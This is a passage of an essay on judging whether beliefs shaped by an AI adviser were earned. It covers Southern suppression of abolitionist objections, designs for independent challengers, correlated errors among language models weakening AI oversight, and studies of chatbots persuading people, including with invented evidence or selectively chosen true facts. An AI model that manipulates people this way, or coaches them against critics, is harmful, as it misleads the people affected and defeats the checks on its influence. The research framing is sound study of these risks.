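White Southerners who defended slavery in the decades before the American Civil War were often very sure they were right. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was a positive good. By then Southerners had also worked hard to control which objections reached them.

In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed a huge quantity of pamphlets and newspapers to ministers, officials and other prominent people in the South. On the night of 29 July, a crowd broke into the Charleston post office and took the sacks containing them, and the next night a crowd burned them. The Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, declined to make Southern postmasters deliver such material, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban it from the Southern mails. Congress refused, and in 1836 it forbade postmasters to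 hold back mail. Postmasters in much of the South continued to do so.

Abolitionists were also sending petitions to Congress. In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without printing it or referring it to a committee. The House renewed this "gag rule" in later sessions and made it stricter in 1840 by refusing even to receive such petitions. It repealed the rule in December 1844, after a long campaign by the former president John Quincy Adams.

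These measures kept out challengers such as Angelina Grimké, the daughter of a slaveholding family in Charleston. In 1836 she published an appeal to the Christian women of the South, whose religion she shared and whose households she knew firsthand. The postmaster destroyed copies that reached Charleston, and the city authorities told her family that she would be arrested if she came home.

The South excluded enslaved people more thoroughly than anyone else, though they could have described what slavery did to them better than any pamphlet from New York. Several states made it a crime to teach them to read, and Southern courts generally would not hear their testimony against white people.

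The control was not complete. Some defenders of slavery read abolitionist writing closely and published replies. George Fitzhugh of Virginia travelled to Connecticut in 1855 to lecture in favour of slavery. They had answers ready for the objections they expected, arguing for instance that the patriarchs of the Bible had owned slaves, or that factory workers in the North lived in worse conditions. But they hardly ever had to answer objections, on equal terms, from a woman whose child had been sold.

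Their confidence was therefore very weak evidence that they were right. A community that burns the pamphlets, sets aside the petitions and refuses to hear the people it has harmed will probably keep its view whether or not it is right. The replies of someone like Fitzhugh are slightly better evidence, because he did seek out some opponents, but he still left out most of the people who knew slavery best.

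Some slaveholders may have suppressed the pamphlets because they knew their case was weak, but many said they were afraid of revolt. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, in which the rebels killed more than fifty white people, a man could be quite certain that slavery was right and still want the pamphlets kept away from his slaves. Suppression does show that the survival of pro-slavery views was poor evidence for them, but the evidence that slavery was wrong was what it did to people.

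### Sampling remedies

The obvious remedy is to take the choice of objections away from the teacher, for example by drawing them at random from a list. This does little good if the adviser can remove objections from the list or pad it with easy ones (see the table). The adviser could also repeat the draw until it went well. If the adviser held separate draws for ten groups of residents and publicised only a group that passed, at least one group would pass about 58% of the time even if the view were faulty. Announcing the date of a single public draw would prevent this, provided nobody held practice draws beforehand.

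Open submission addresses the removal of objections, because anyone can put one on the list. But it makes padding easier, particularly now that an AI system can write a thousand plausible but weak objections in an afternoon. Someone then has to merge duplicates and throw out nonsense, and whoever does this regains much of the control that open submission took away. A better arrangement would let critics rank the objections and guarantee a hearing for those they rank highest, though the adviser's supporters might pose as critics and vote for objections that are easy to answer. People who are afraid of their neighbours may not submit anything, so a town could run a fully open process and still not hear from the parents it had shamed.

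Giving each side equal time is a poor substitute for presenting all the objections or a random selection of them. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reported one result for each treatment in every round. The beliefs of policy makers who relied on this journalist were never more accurate than those of policy makers who saw all the results or two chosen at random, and were often much less accurate. These policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly. The comparison is loose because morality has no agreed count of results on each side, but hearing one speaker for and one against would similarly hide that an objection was one of three that residents couldn't answer.

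Another possibility is to fix the objections before the teaching begins. In the first year, the town's critics could write down the ten objections they thought strongest and give them to someone outside the town, who would keep them sealed until the tenth year. The adviser could then no longer choose objections to suit what residents had learned. But if it saw the list, it could teach to it, and a capable adviser could probably guess most of the objections anyway. The list would also go out of date. Nobody in the first year would have thought of parents buying houses beside the best school, because the rule had not yet given parents a reason to do so.

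A teacher who publicly commits to one test can still add others in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a persuader who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only the results she likes. She can't persuade as effectively as she could if the listener knew she had no extra experiments, provided that the listener is sufficiently unsure how many more she can run and that she would gain from picking among them. An honest adviser therefore has a reason of its own to agree in advance that only the sealed list will count, and to let an inspector see its records.

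The objections that critics wrote in the first year could be combined with a few newer ones, and a public draw could decide the order. Somebody would have to keep the list, admit the newer objections and run the draw. The residents would probably ask the adviser to recommend someone.

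## Independence of the challengers

Suppose the adviser recommends Ruth, a retired magistrate, to keep the list of objections and put them to residents. She is honest, refuses a fee, and privately thinks the rule about school places goes too far. But she has talked to the adviser about most things for ten years, and she would ask its opinion before adding a new objection.

A challenger can be independent of the teacher in four respects:

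- selection: neither the teacher nor anyone it recommended chose her;
- pay and punishment: the teacher and its supporters can't reward her for going easy or make her suffer for being thorough;
- teaching: she didn't learn how to think about the question from the teacher;
- sincerity: she believes the objections she makes.

Ruth is sincere and takes no money, but the adviser chose and taught her. If the savers hired an actor from the city to read out their case, the actor would lack only sincerity. Records can show who chose and paid a challenger, but it is harder to find out who taught her, because people forget where they picked up their ideas.

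### A common blind spot

Suppose the town's view has a fault, and each challenger has a 0.3 chance of finding it. If ten challengers search independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Now suppose the adviser taught all ten, and there is a 0.4 chance that its teaching hides the fault from every one of them. For example, it may always have described good school places as fixed in number, so that nobody thinks to ask whether the school could take more children. Then

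P(all ten miss) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.42

With a hundred challengers who share a teacher, a faulty view still has a 40% chance of surviving, and adding more of them cannot lower it. Adding a challenger with a different teacher lowers it much more. The table assumes that a sound view always survives and starts from a 50% probability that the view is sound. In the last row, the second teacher has a separate 40% chance of hiding the fault from everyone it taught.

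| Challengers | All miss the fault | Probability of "sound" after survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent | 3% | 97% |
| Ten with the same teacher | 42% | 71% |
| A hundred with the same teacher | 40% | 71% |
| Ten with the same teacher and one independent | 29% | 77% |
| Ten with one teacher and ten with another | 17% | 85% |

Comparing the challengers in pairs may not reveal that they lack independence. With the shared teacher, each misses the fault 82% of the time, and any two both miss it 69% of the time. Two independent challengers with the same individual miss rate would both miss it 67% of the time, which is almost the same. The gap is much larger for the whole group, since ten independent challengers would all miss the fault only 14% of the time, a third of the true figure.

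### Language models as challengers

AI systems are convenient challengers because they can argue any side at any time and have no social ties in the town. The town could ask systems from ten companies to argue against its rule. This would help less if the systems tended to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and also found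 that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Replacing weak AI challengers with better ones may therefore make the challengers less independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

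effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The "right" answer was whatever most of a hundred human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared mistakes may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

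This objection doesn't apply to mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails, which is the difficulty the inspector had. Seventeen problems are too few to measure the gap precisely.

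Drawing challengers from different companies may help very little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to infer which claims each one accepted. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as how much their errors overlap, and a less similar partner may also be less accurate.

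Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without knowing the right answers, which is useful for moral questions. An investigator separately asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and anyone can see this without doing the arithmetic. The town could likewise ask its challengers on different days whether the couple's gift of a deposit left another family worse off, and whether it left no other family worse off. But the check can't detect challengers who accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. A thorough teacher would probably produce that kind of mistake, as an elenchus can leave someone with consistent but false beliefs.

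*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the town's problem, which is about thinking of objections rather than answering questions correctly. It compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop worrying about perfect sterility.

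The researchers then told the models to make their arguments as varied as possible. Together, the five models recovered 98% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 68% of those that only one writer had made. They tended to miss narrow arguments specific to a situation, such as one the savers' daughter might make, that she had planned her life around her parents' promise. They also produced many arguments that none of the human writers had made, and a few of those might be good objections that people overlook.

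Some evidence suggests that AI systems vary more on moral questions. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a standard questionnaire about moral values to models from most major companies. The models relied on different values, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Two systems that weigh loyalty and fairness differently might well notice different faults. But both could still miss a fault that depends on a fact neither considered, such as whether the school has empty classrooms. The town could sensibly use several AI systems to gather the familiar objections, then pay people to look for the rest.

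### Who chooses and pays the challenger

The best evidence on selection and pay comes from pollution audits. Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. The fee was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They kept 240 plants under the old rules and randomly assigned 233 to new ones. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes the main changes. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, and had independent teams repeat a fifth of the readings.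 In the second year, accurate auditors also earned a bonus.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. The plants then cut their pollution. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the state's pollution regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

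The false readings looked like those of an ordinary plant that had narrowly passed. A challenger who depends on the adviser might similarly raise a serious objection and then drop it just before it becomes awkward, which would look to the audience like a close contest. If every challenger over ten years has nearly won, an outsider should therefore check who invited them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have been enough without the flat fee, the rechecks and the bonus. The rechecks would also be hard to copy, because a second team can repeat a chimney reading but can't measure how hard someone pressed an objection. The closest substitute may be to show the savers a transcript and ask whether the challenger said what they would have said.

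A common pool would protect challengers from the adviser only if somebody else controlled it. It also wouldn't protect them from their neighbours. If residents shun anyone who speaks up for the savers, a local plumber who does so may lose customers, however much the pool pays him for the evening. A plumber from fifty miles away can be blunter because his customers live elsewhere.

### Sincere and assigned opponents

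Mill wanted learners to hear objections from people who believe them. Such people may search harder for arguments, and listeners may respond differently to an argument when they think the speaker means it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested the effect on listeners by giving sincere and assigned dissenters the same script.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains Nemeth's own account. In the first experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions, communicated by computer, and had to agree on compensation for someone with an injury. All participants favoured less than $150,000. Each participant read messages, written in advance by the experimenters, in which two of the others agreed. The third agreed too, argued for a much larger sum as her own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

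Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who had read the same arguments from a devil's advocate thought of more points in favour of their own position. An adviser that asked its supporters to play the critics might therefore strengthen residents' confidence while appearing to test it.

In a second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real view, knew she disagreed with what she was saying, or knew she agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants proposed solutions. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant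 difference, including the one known to believe her own arguments.

That last result is surprising, because the only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that someone had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a speaker in a role because they can't hope to change her mind. If so, the town should invite the savers to speak for themselves, and avoid introducing them as devil's advocates. The Catholic Church did something similar when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It had abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, and it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens was plainly sincere, though the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

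Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show whether sincere dissent makes people more likely to find a fault in a moral view. Other studies have also found more benefit in devil's advocates. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reported that an assigned dissenter made groups less biased, though not by as much as a genuine one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate in a group that agreed.

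Genuine disagreement and devil's advocacy may work best together. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

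Perhaps having a devil's advocate makes it easier for someone with real doubts to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI system played this role in group discussions, and a junior member who disagreed with the others said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle. An AI critic in the town hall might change few minds by its own arguments and still be useful if it encouraged a doubtful resident to speak.

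### Anderson on the people a view harms

Ten sincere, unpaid strangers could satisfy all four conditions and still know nothing about saving for twenty years on a modest wage. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues from the history of slavery and its abolition, in Britain and elsewhere, that the people whom a moral view harms are especially important challengers. In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), her argument goes roughly like this:

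1. People with power over others can impose moral rules that suit themselves.
2. This biases their judgement, often without their noticing, and arguing with one another doesn't correct a bias they share.
3. The people whom the rules harm have a different view of them, and know what it is like to live under them.
4. Complaints are not enough, because the powerful can listen politely and carry on as before.
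5. So correcting the bias takes contention, meaning protest, disobedience and other action that disrupts the usual way of doing things.

Anderson's example of a biased ally is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He thought women should have their rights immediately, but, partly to spare slave owners' fortunes, he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades. Though he was able and arguing on the right side, he apparently didn't notice that he was treating the two groups differently.

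In Britain, abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Enslaved people in the colonies also acted for themselves. By the 1820s they were taking complaints against owners and overseers to colonial magistrates. Records of these cases reached London, where abolitionists used them to argue for immediate emancipation. Large revolts broke out in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

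Resistance can also be evidence. American slaveholders claimed that free workers in the North were worse off than slaves. Anderson points out that a steady stream of people escaped to the North, while no free workers went south and asked to be slaves. Slaveholders would have had more trouble explaining this than disputing an abolitionist's argument.

Historians disagree about how much of the change contention explains. Animal Charity Evaluators says that historians give the threat of slave uprisings no major role in Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, and that opponents of abolition mentioned the threat far more often than supporters did. It accepts that the Demerara revolt later made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the history of abolition, the interviewer describes antislavery feeling as widespread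 by the 1780s. The interviewee says that seeing that slavery is wrong takes no great insight, but that people often justify what makes them uncomfortable because it is hard to know how to act on it. If that is right, contention may mostly have made people act on a belief they already held. History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026) shows that historians still weigh economic causes against the actions of enslaved people. Anderson's argument fits emancipation in 1833 better than the abolition of the trade in 1807, and even for 1833 it is hard to separate the cause she proposes from the others.

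A more fundamental objection is that contention is a kind of pressure. If a plantation owner gives up slavery because revolts have ruined his profits, his update is unearned, since the same losses would have moved him even if slavery had been right. Rich parents in the town could also withhold their taxes until the council dropped the rule, and this would be no evidence that the rule was wrong.

Anderson can answer part of this. She thinks the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could accept together, so when hundreds of thousands of people refuse to live under a rule, their refusal is direct evidence against it. In the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University, she also asks how we can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. She answers by looking at how people changed their minds, and gives more credit to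 a process that counteracts the bias of the powerful.

When people refuse to follow a rule, their refusal can be evidence, but the disruption it causes is only pressure. An investigator should therefore ask whether someone changed their view because of what they learned from the protest or because of the disruption. It is also unclear whose refusal should count most in the town. The rule harms the couple who saved for their daughter, but the young woman whom the daughter outbid would be worse off without it. Neither family has much power. Anderson's argument gives a good reason to hear both, but it doesn't establish which of them is right.

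### When everyone has had the same teacher

The more successful the adviser is, the harder it is to find an independent challenger. If the neighbouring towns use it too, it will have taught their teachers, journalists and clergy, along with anyone the town might ask to choose the challengers. No challenger can then be fully independent, but some may still be more independent than others.

The challengers could be residents who never accepted the new view. They have heard the adviser for ten years and know the town, but some of them may only be stubborn. Suppose that 200 residents would reject any new moral view, and that another 100 reject this one because they have seen a fault in it. A challenger picked at random from these 300 is twice as likely to be stubborn as perceptive, and an outsider may find both kinds equally sure of themselves. Knowing what else they have rejected would help.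 Someone who came to agree with the adviser on thirty other moral questions, but not on this one, is more likely to have a reason worth hearing than someone who has never agreed with it.

A stubborn person can have a good objection, and residents can consider it without trusting his judgement. But he would be a poor judge of whether they had answered it, because no answer would satisfy him.

Outsiders may be incompetent, but even an incompetent outsider can be more useful than another challenger with the same teacher. With ten taught challengers, the chance that everyone misses the fault is 42%. Adding an outsider who would find it only one time in ten reduces the chance to about 37.5%, and no number of additional taught challengers could bring it that low. However, a poor challenger will also raise bad objections. Residents will spend evenings dealing with these, which may leave them surer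 of their view than they should be.

A hostile outsider, such as a company that sells a competing adviser, has a strong reason to search for faults and might find one that friendlier critics missed. But it also has a reason to invent figures that residents can't check. The town could let hostile critics speak but have someone verify their factual claims first, as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' readings.

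Communities the adviser has never taught are probably the best source of challengers. Some might exist by chance, such as a village with its own language that the adviser doesn't speak well, or a religious settlement that refuses such systems. A region could also keep one town free of the adviser. Its people would know about schools, savings and children from experience, without having learned from the adviser which objections are serious.

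Challengers from another community would still have had some teacher. A religious settlement may have its own blind spot about inheritance, and ten challengers who grew up there might all share it. The last row of the earlier table shows that ten of them and ten taught residents would still do much better together than twenty of either group. Adding ten people from a third community, with its own teacher and another separate 0.4 chance of a blind spot, would reduce the chance that everyone misses the fault from 17% to about 7%. These figures would be too optimistic if the blind spots were related, for example because all three communities had inherited the same assumption.

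That could easily happen with the town's rule. Before the adviser came, few residents saw anything wrong with buying a school place, and people elsewhere may still think as they did. If so, disagreement from a community the adviser hasn't taught shows mainly that nobody has persuaded it. The investigator should look at the objections that community produces and also try giving it the adviser's reasons without any rehearsals. If many people there changed their minds after hearing the reasons and the best replies to them, this would suggest that the reasons can persuade without coaching. If hardly anyone did, the investigator would have reason to suspect that something else had persuaded the town, though people in the other community may also have had more to lose.

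An untaught community also shows what happens when people live by a different rule. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery, and how freed people helped shape ideas of freedom by contesting the terms. She calls such attempts experiments in living, and thinks they are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. A family from the untaught town could tell residents whether buying school places had divided their neighbours, or whether the school had built another classroom instead.

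If the adviser gives good advice about debt, people in a community kept untaught will lose money so that others can test a moral view. They should be able to refuse to take part, and individuals should be free to start using the adviser whenever they like, so the community may not stay untaught for long.

Challengers can also lose their independence by studying the adviser's case. They have to study it to object well, but if they do so for long enough, they come to think like the adviser. They should write down their objections before they read any of the adviser's replies, and the town should ask different challengers about the next question.

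## Experiments on beliefs changed by conversation with AI

Most researchers who study persuasion by AI ask people's opinions before a conversation with an AI system, again straight afterwards, and sometimes once more after weeks or months. The later surveys show whether a change lasts, but not whether it survives an objection, which an independent challenger can test. An opinion can last for years because nobody disputes it, and someone can defend a new opinion well on the day she adopts it but lose interest in it within months.

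### Whether the changes last

When an AI system changes people's political opinions, most of the change wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had an AI system or a human try to persuade people about British policy questions in text conversations. Immediately afterwards, the AI systems had moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

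Studies with shorter follow-ups find that more of the effect remains. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced account of it. The praise moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect fell to 0.101 three weeks later.

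| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act is | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues | 5–10 months | About 14% |

Only the first row is about moral views. It comes from the Hong Kong experiment in which a chatbot argued for leniency or strictness. Of the 53 participants, 47 came back after about two weeks, and their ratings had moved slightly further from where they began. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but the extra movement could easily be due to chance. Only 26 people contributed to the result on stricter judgements, because many participants had rated no act leniently enough for the chatbot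 to argue for strictness. The sample is too small, and the delay too short, to show that changes in moral views last better than changes in political ones.

It is also unclear how deep the change went. Participants rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, which the chatbot had not been told to influence. Overall, these ratings shifted slightly right after the chats, but the shift was gone two weeks later. One might expect someone who had come to understand why it is wrong for a manager to promote an incompetent relative to want a stiffer penalty for it. But people can think an act very wrong and still not want anyone punished, so the lack of a lasting shift is only a hint that the change was shallow.

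Participants rated the persuading chatbot about as convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the influence. They may be right, but the ratings they report don't include a direct question about whether the chatbot was trying to change anyone's mind. The small-talk chatbot, which talked about cats and dogs, had nothing to convince people of, so the ratings may mostly reflect how pleasant each conversation was.

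Nobody argued against the new ratings before the second visit, so the experiment shows that the changes lasted but doesn't test whether they would withstand counter-argument. A participant who had become stricter about the manager might have changed her mind again if someone had pointed out that small family firms often run on trust between relatives.

Persistence might still be weak evidence that people thought about what they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues note that opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, but their own results make persistence hard to rely on as a sign of thought. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', although participants were very poor at telling its true claims from its false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made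 things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. An opinion can therefore last ten months even if the influence that produced it would have worked nearly as well with invented facts.

All these participants knew which subject they were discussing, but an adviser could also slip its views into conversations about other things. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave people a general-purpose chatbot and secretly told it to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot never found a chance to raise the subject with 40% of the people it was meant to influence, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

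This is reassuring about subjects that seldom come up, but less so about the town, where residents ask the adviser about school policy and it argues openly in both versions. If the effect of one conversation fades over several months, the adviser can have another.

### Correcting beliefs that an AI system produced

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that are the nearest thing to a survival test. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a language model that argued either for the theory or against it.

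In Study 1, the model was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. Changes of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against (16%) than among those who heard the case for (7%). Even so, people who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger than the other group did.

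Participants who had heard the case for the theory then read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Next, they talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, one participant's belief in a theory about aircraft trails and government mind control rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

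This result looks like a success for the survival test. A coin toss decided which way the model would push, so the raised beliefs were about as clearly unearned as a researcher could make them, and they collapsed when challenged. But there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result.

The correction combined a rebuttal with a disclosure. People who have just learned that an AI system may have lied to them have reason to drop the belief before they hear any counter-argument, and they may also guess what the researchers want them to say. To separate the effects of the disclosure and the rebuttal, researchers would need one group that receives only the disclosure and another that receives only the rebuttal. A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests that a disclosure alone may do little. Researchers told some participants beforehand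 that a chatbot would promote certain products and labelled those products "Sponsored", but 55.5% of these participants still chose one. However, promoting a book is much less alarming than inventing evidence, and people may react differently to a disclosure made before the conversation than to one made afterwards.

The second model also had advantages that a visitor to the town would lack. It could read the first model's instructions and everything that model had said, it spoke to people within minutes, and the first model hadn't prepared them for a rebuttal. A visitor arrives years later, without a transcript, and meets people who have practised answering rebuttals.

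Some of the false belief may have remained after the correction, even though people ended below their starting point. In Study 1, people who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, while those who had been misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 points below. In Study 2 the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. The difference could also arise because the correction only rebutted particular claims, whereas the model arguing against the theory made the fullest case it could.

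The most serious gap for the survival test is that the other group, who had become more sceptical, never had their new beliefs attacked in the same way. In the first three studies, they received no correction. In Study 4, they had a second conversation and their scepticism held, but that conversation only rebutted the first model's false claims and didn't argue for the conspiracy theory. The experiments therefore show that beliefs based on invented evidence can fail, but not that better-founded ones would have survived an equally forceful attack. They give a rough idea of the likelihood ratio's denominator but no information about its numerator. Researchers could fill the gap by having a model argue for the theory to people who had just abandoned it, provided that they corrected everyone at the end.

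Study 3 helps explain why the beliefs changed. The researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but the case for them now raised it by only 4.55. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model didn't promote the theory when asked to, and often argued against it instead. When it did try to promote the theory, it still had 64% of the effect it had in Study 2.

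The 64% figure counts against the hope that honesty about facts would be enough. Costello and colleagues found that about nine in ten of the participants' theories were false, so the model was mostly leading people towards false conclusions with largely true claims. It chose suggestive facts and omitted their context, much as an adviser can select real objections from sincere critics. Because most of the claims are true, a challenger who looks for false statements will find few to correct.

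The moral case may be even harder. A theory about aircraft trails depends on claims that people can check, and it fails if those claims turn out to be invented. The town's view about school places depends partly on facts, such as how many children lose out, but also on how much parents owe their own children. If the adviser misled residents about that obligation, a second model would have no list of false claims to check.

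### Moral learning in real conversations

In experiments like these, researchers choose the subject and the side in advance. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which people brought their own questions, and found no distorted value judgements. Their rubric is meant to recognise moral learning without testing whether the new view survives counter-argument.

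The classifier first rated how far a conversation could distort someone's values. It rated a conversation "none" if the assistant offered several perspectives and asked what mattered to the user, and "severe" if the user treated the assistant's values as more authoritative than their own across several parts of life. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 2,100 was severe and about 1 in 70 was mild, which would be roughly 700 and 21,000 of the 1.5 million. These figures measure the potential for distortion, not actual harm.

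Only conversations rated moderate or higher were then assessed for whether distortion had actually happened. The default answer was "unknown", and a "yes" required the user to have later regretted or disowned the new view. The signs of genuine learning included relief, a sense of ownership, arguing back, and connecting the new view to deeper commitments.

Arguing back is the most useful of these signs because only it tests the teacher. A user who says "That doesn't seem right" and then changes her mind after a good answer has at least given the assistant a chance to fail. But a coach can invite questions it has prepared for, so a transcript full of questions could come from either version of the town. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations rated moderate or severe, users very often asked for a moral verdict and rarely disputed it.

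The researchers found no distorted value judgements, but this is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. They couldn't find any clear examples to check this part of the classifier against while developing it, so they didn't know how many cases it would miss.

The classifier did flag some distorted value judgements in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. The flagged conversations received fewer favourable ratings than average, as expected, because the rubric required regret. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, where regret was not required, received more favourable ratings than average. An assistant trained on such ratings would have some incentive to give moral verdicts.

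### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI system changes people's moral views and an independent opponent then argues against the new views. Researchers have carried out each half separately. Teng and colleagues changed people's moral views but did not then challenge the new ones. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, read aloud an AI system's argument against their answer, and judged again. The argument challenged participants' own initial judgements, not views an AI system had given them.

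An experiment that combined the two would need some updates that people had earned and some that they hadn't. Unearned updates are easy to produce, but researchers can't directly observe whether a particular person earned her view. They can, however, estimate how many people in a group did by varying whether the reasons given are good.

Suppose the participants are unsure whether it is acceptable for parents to buy places at a better school. An AI system teaches half of them openly, as in version A, and presents the opposing case as its supporters would. It coaches the other half, as in version B, warning them about critics and giving them replies to rehearse. It tells both groups that the practice deprives many poorer children of a place, and everyone can look at the school's records. The records support this claim for a randomly chosen half of each group and contradict it for the rest.

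If 40% of the openly taught people adopt the view when the records support it and 10% do when the records contradict it, then about three-quarters of the changes in the first case depended on the reason being good. If the figures for the coached group are 40% and 38%, hardly any of that group's changes depended on it. This measure follows the definition of an earned update directly, because it compares how people respond to good reasons and bad ones.

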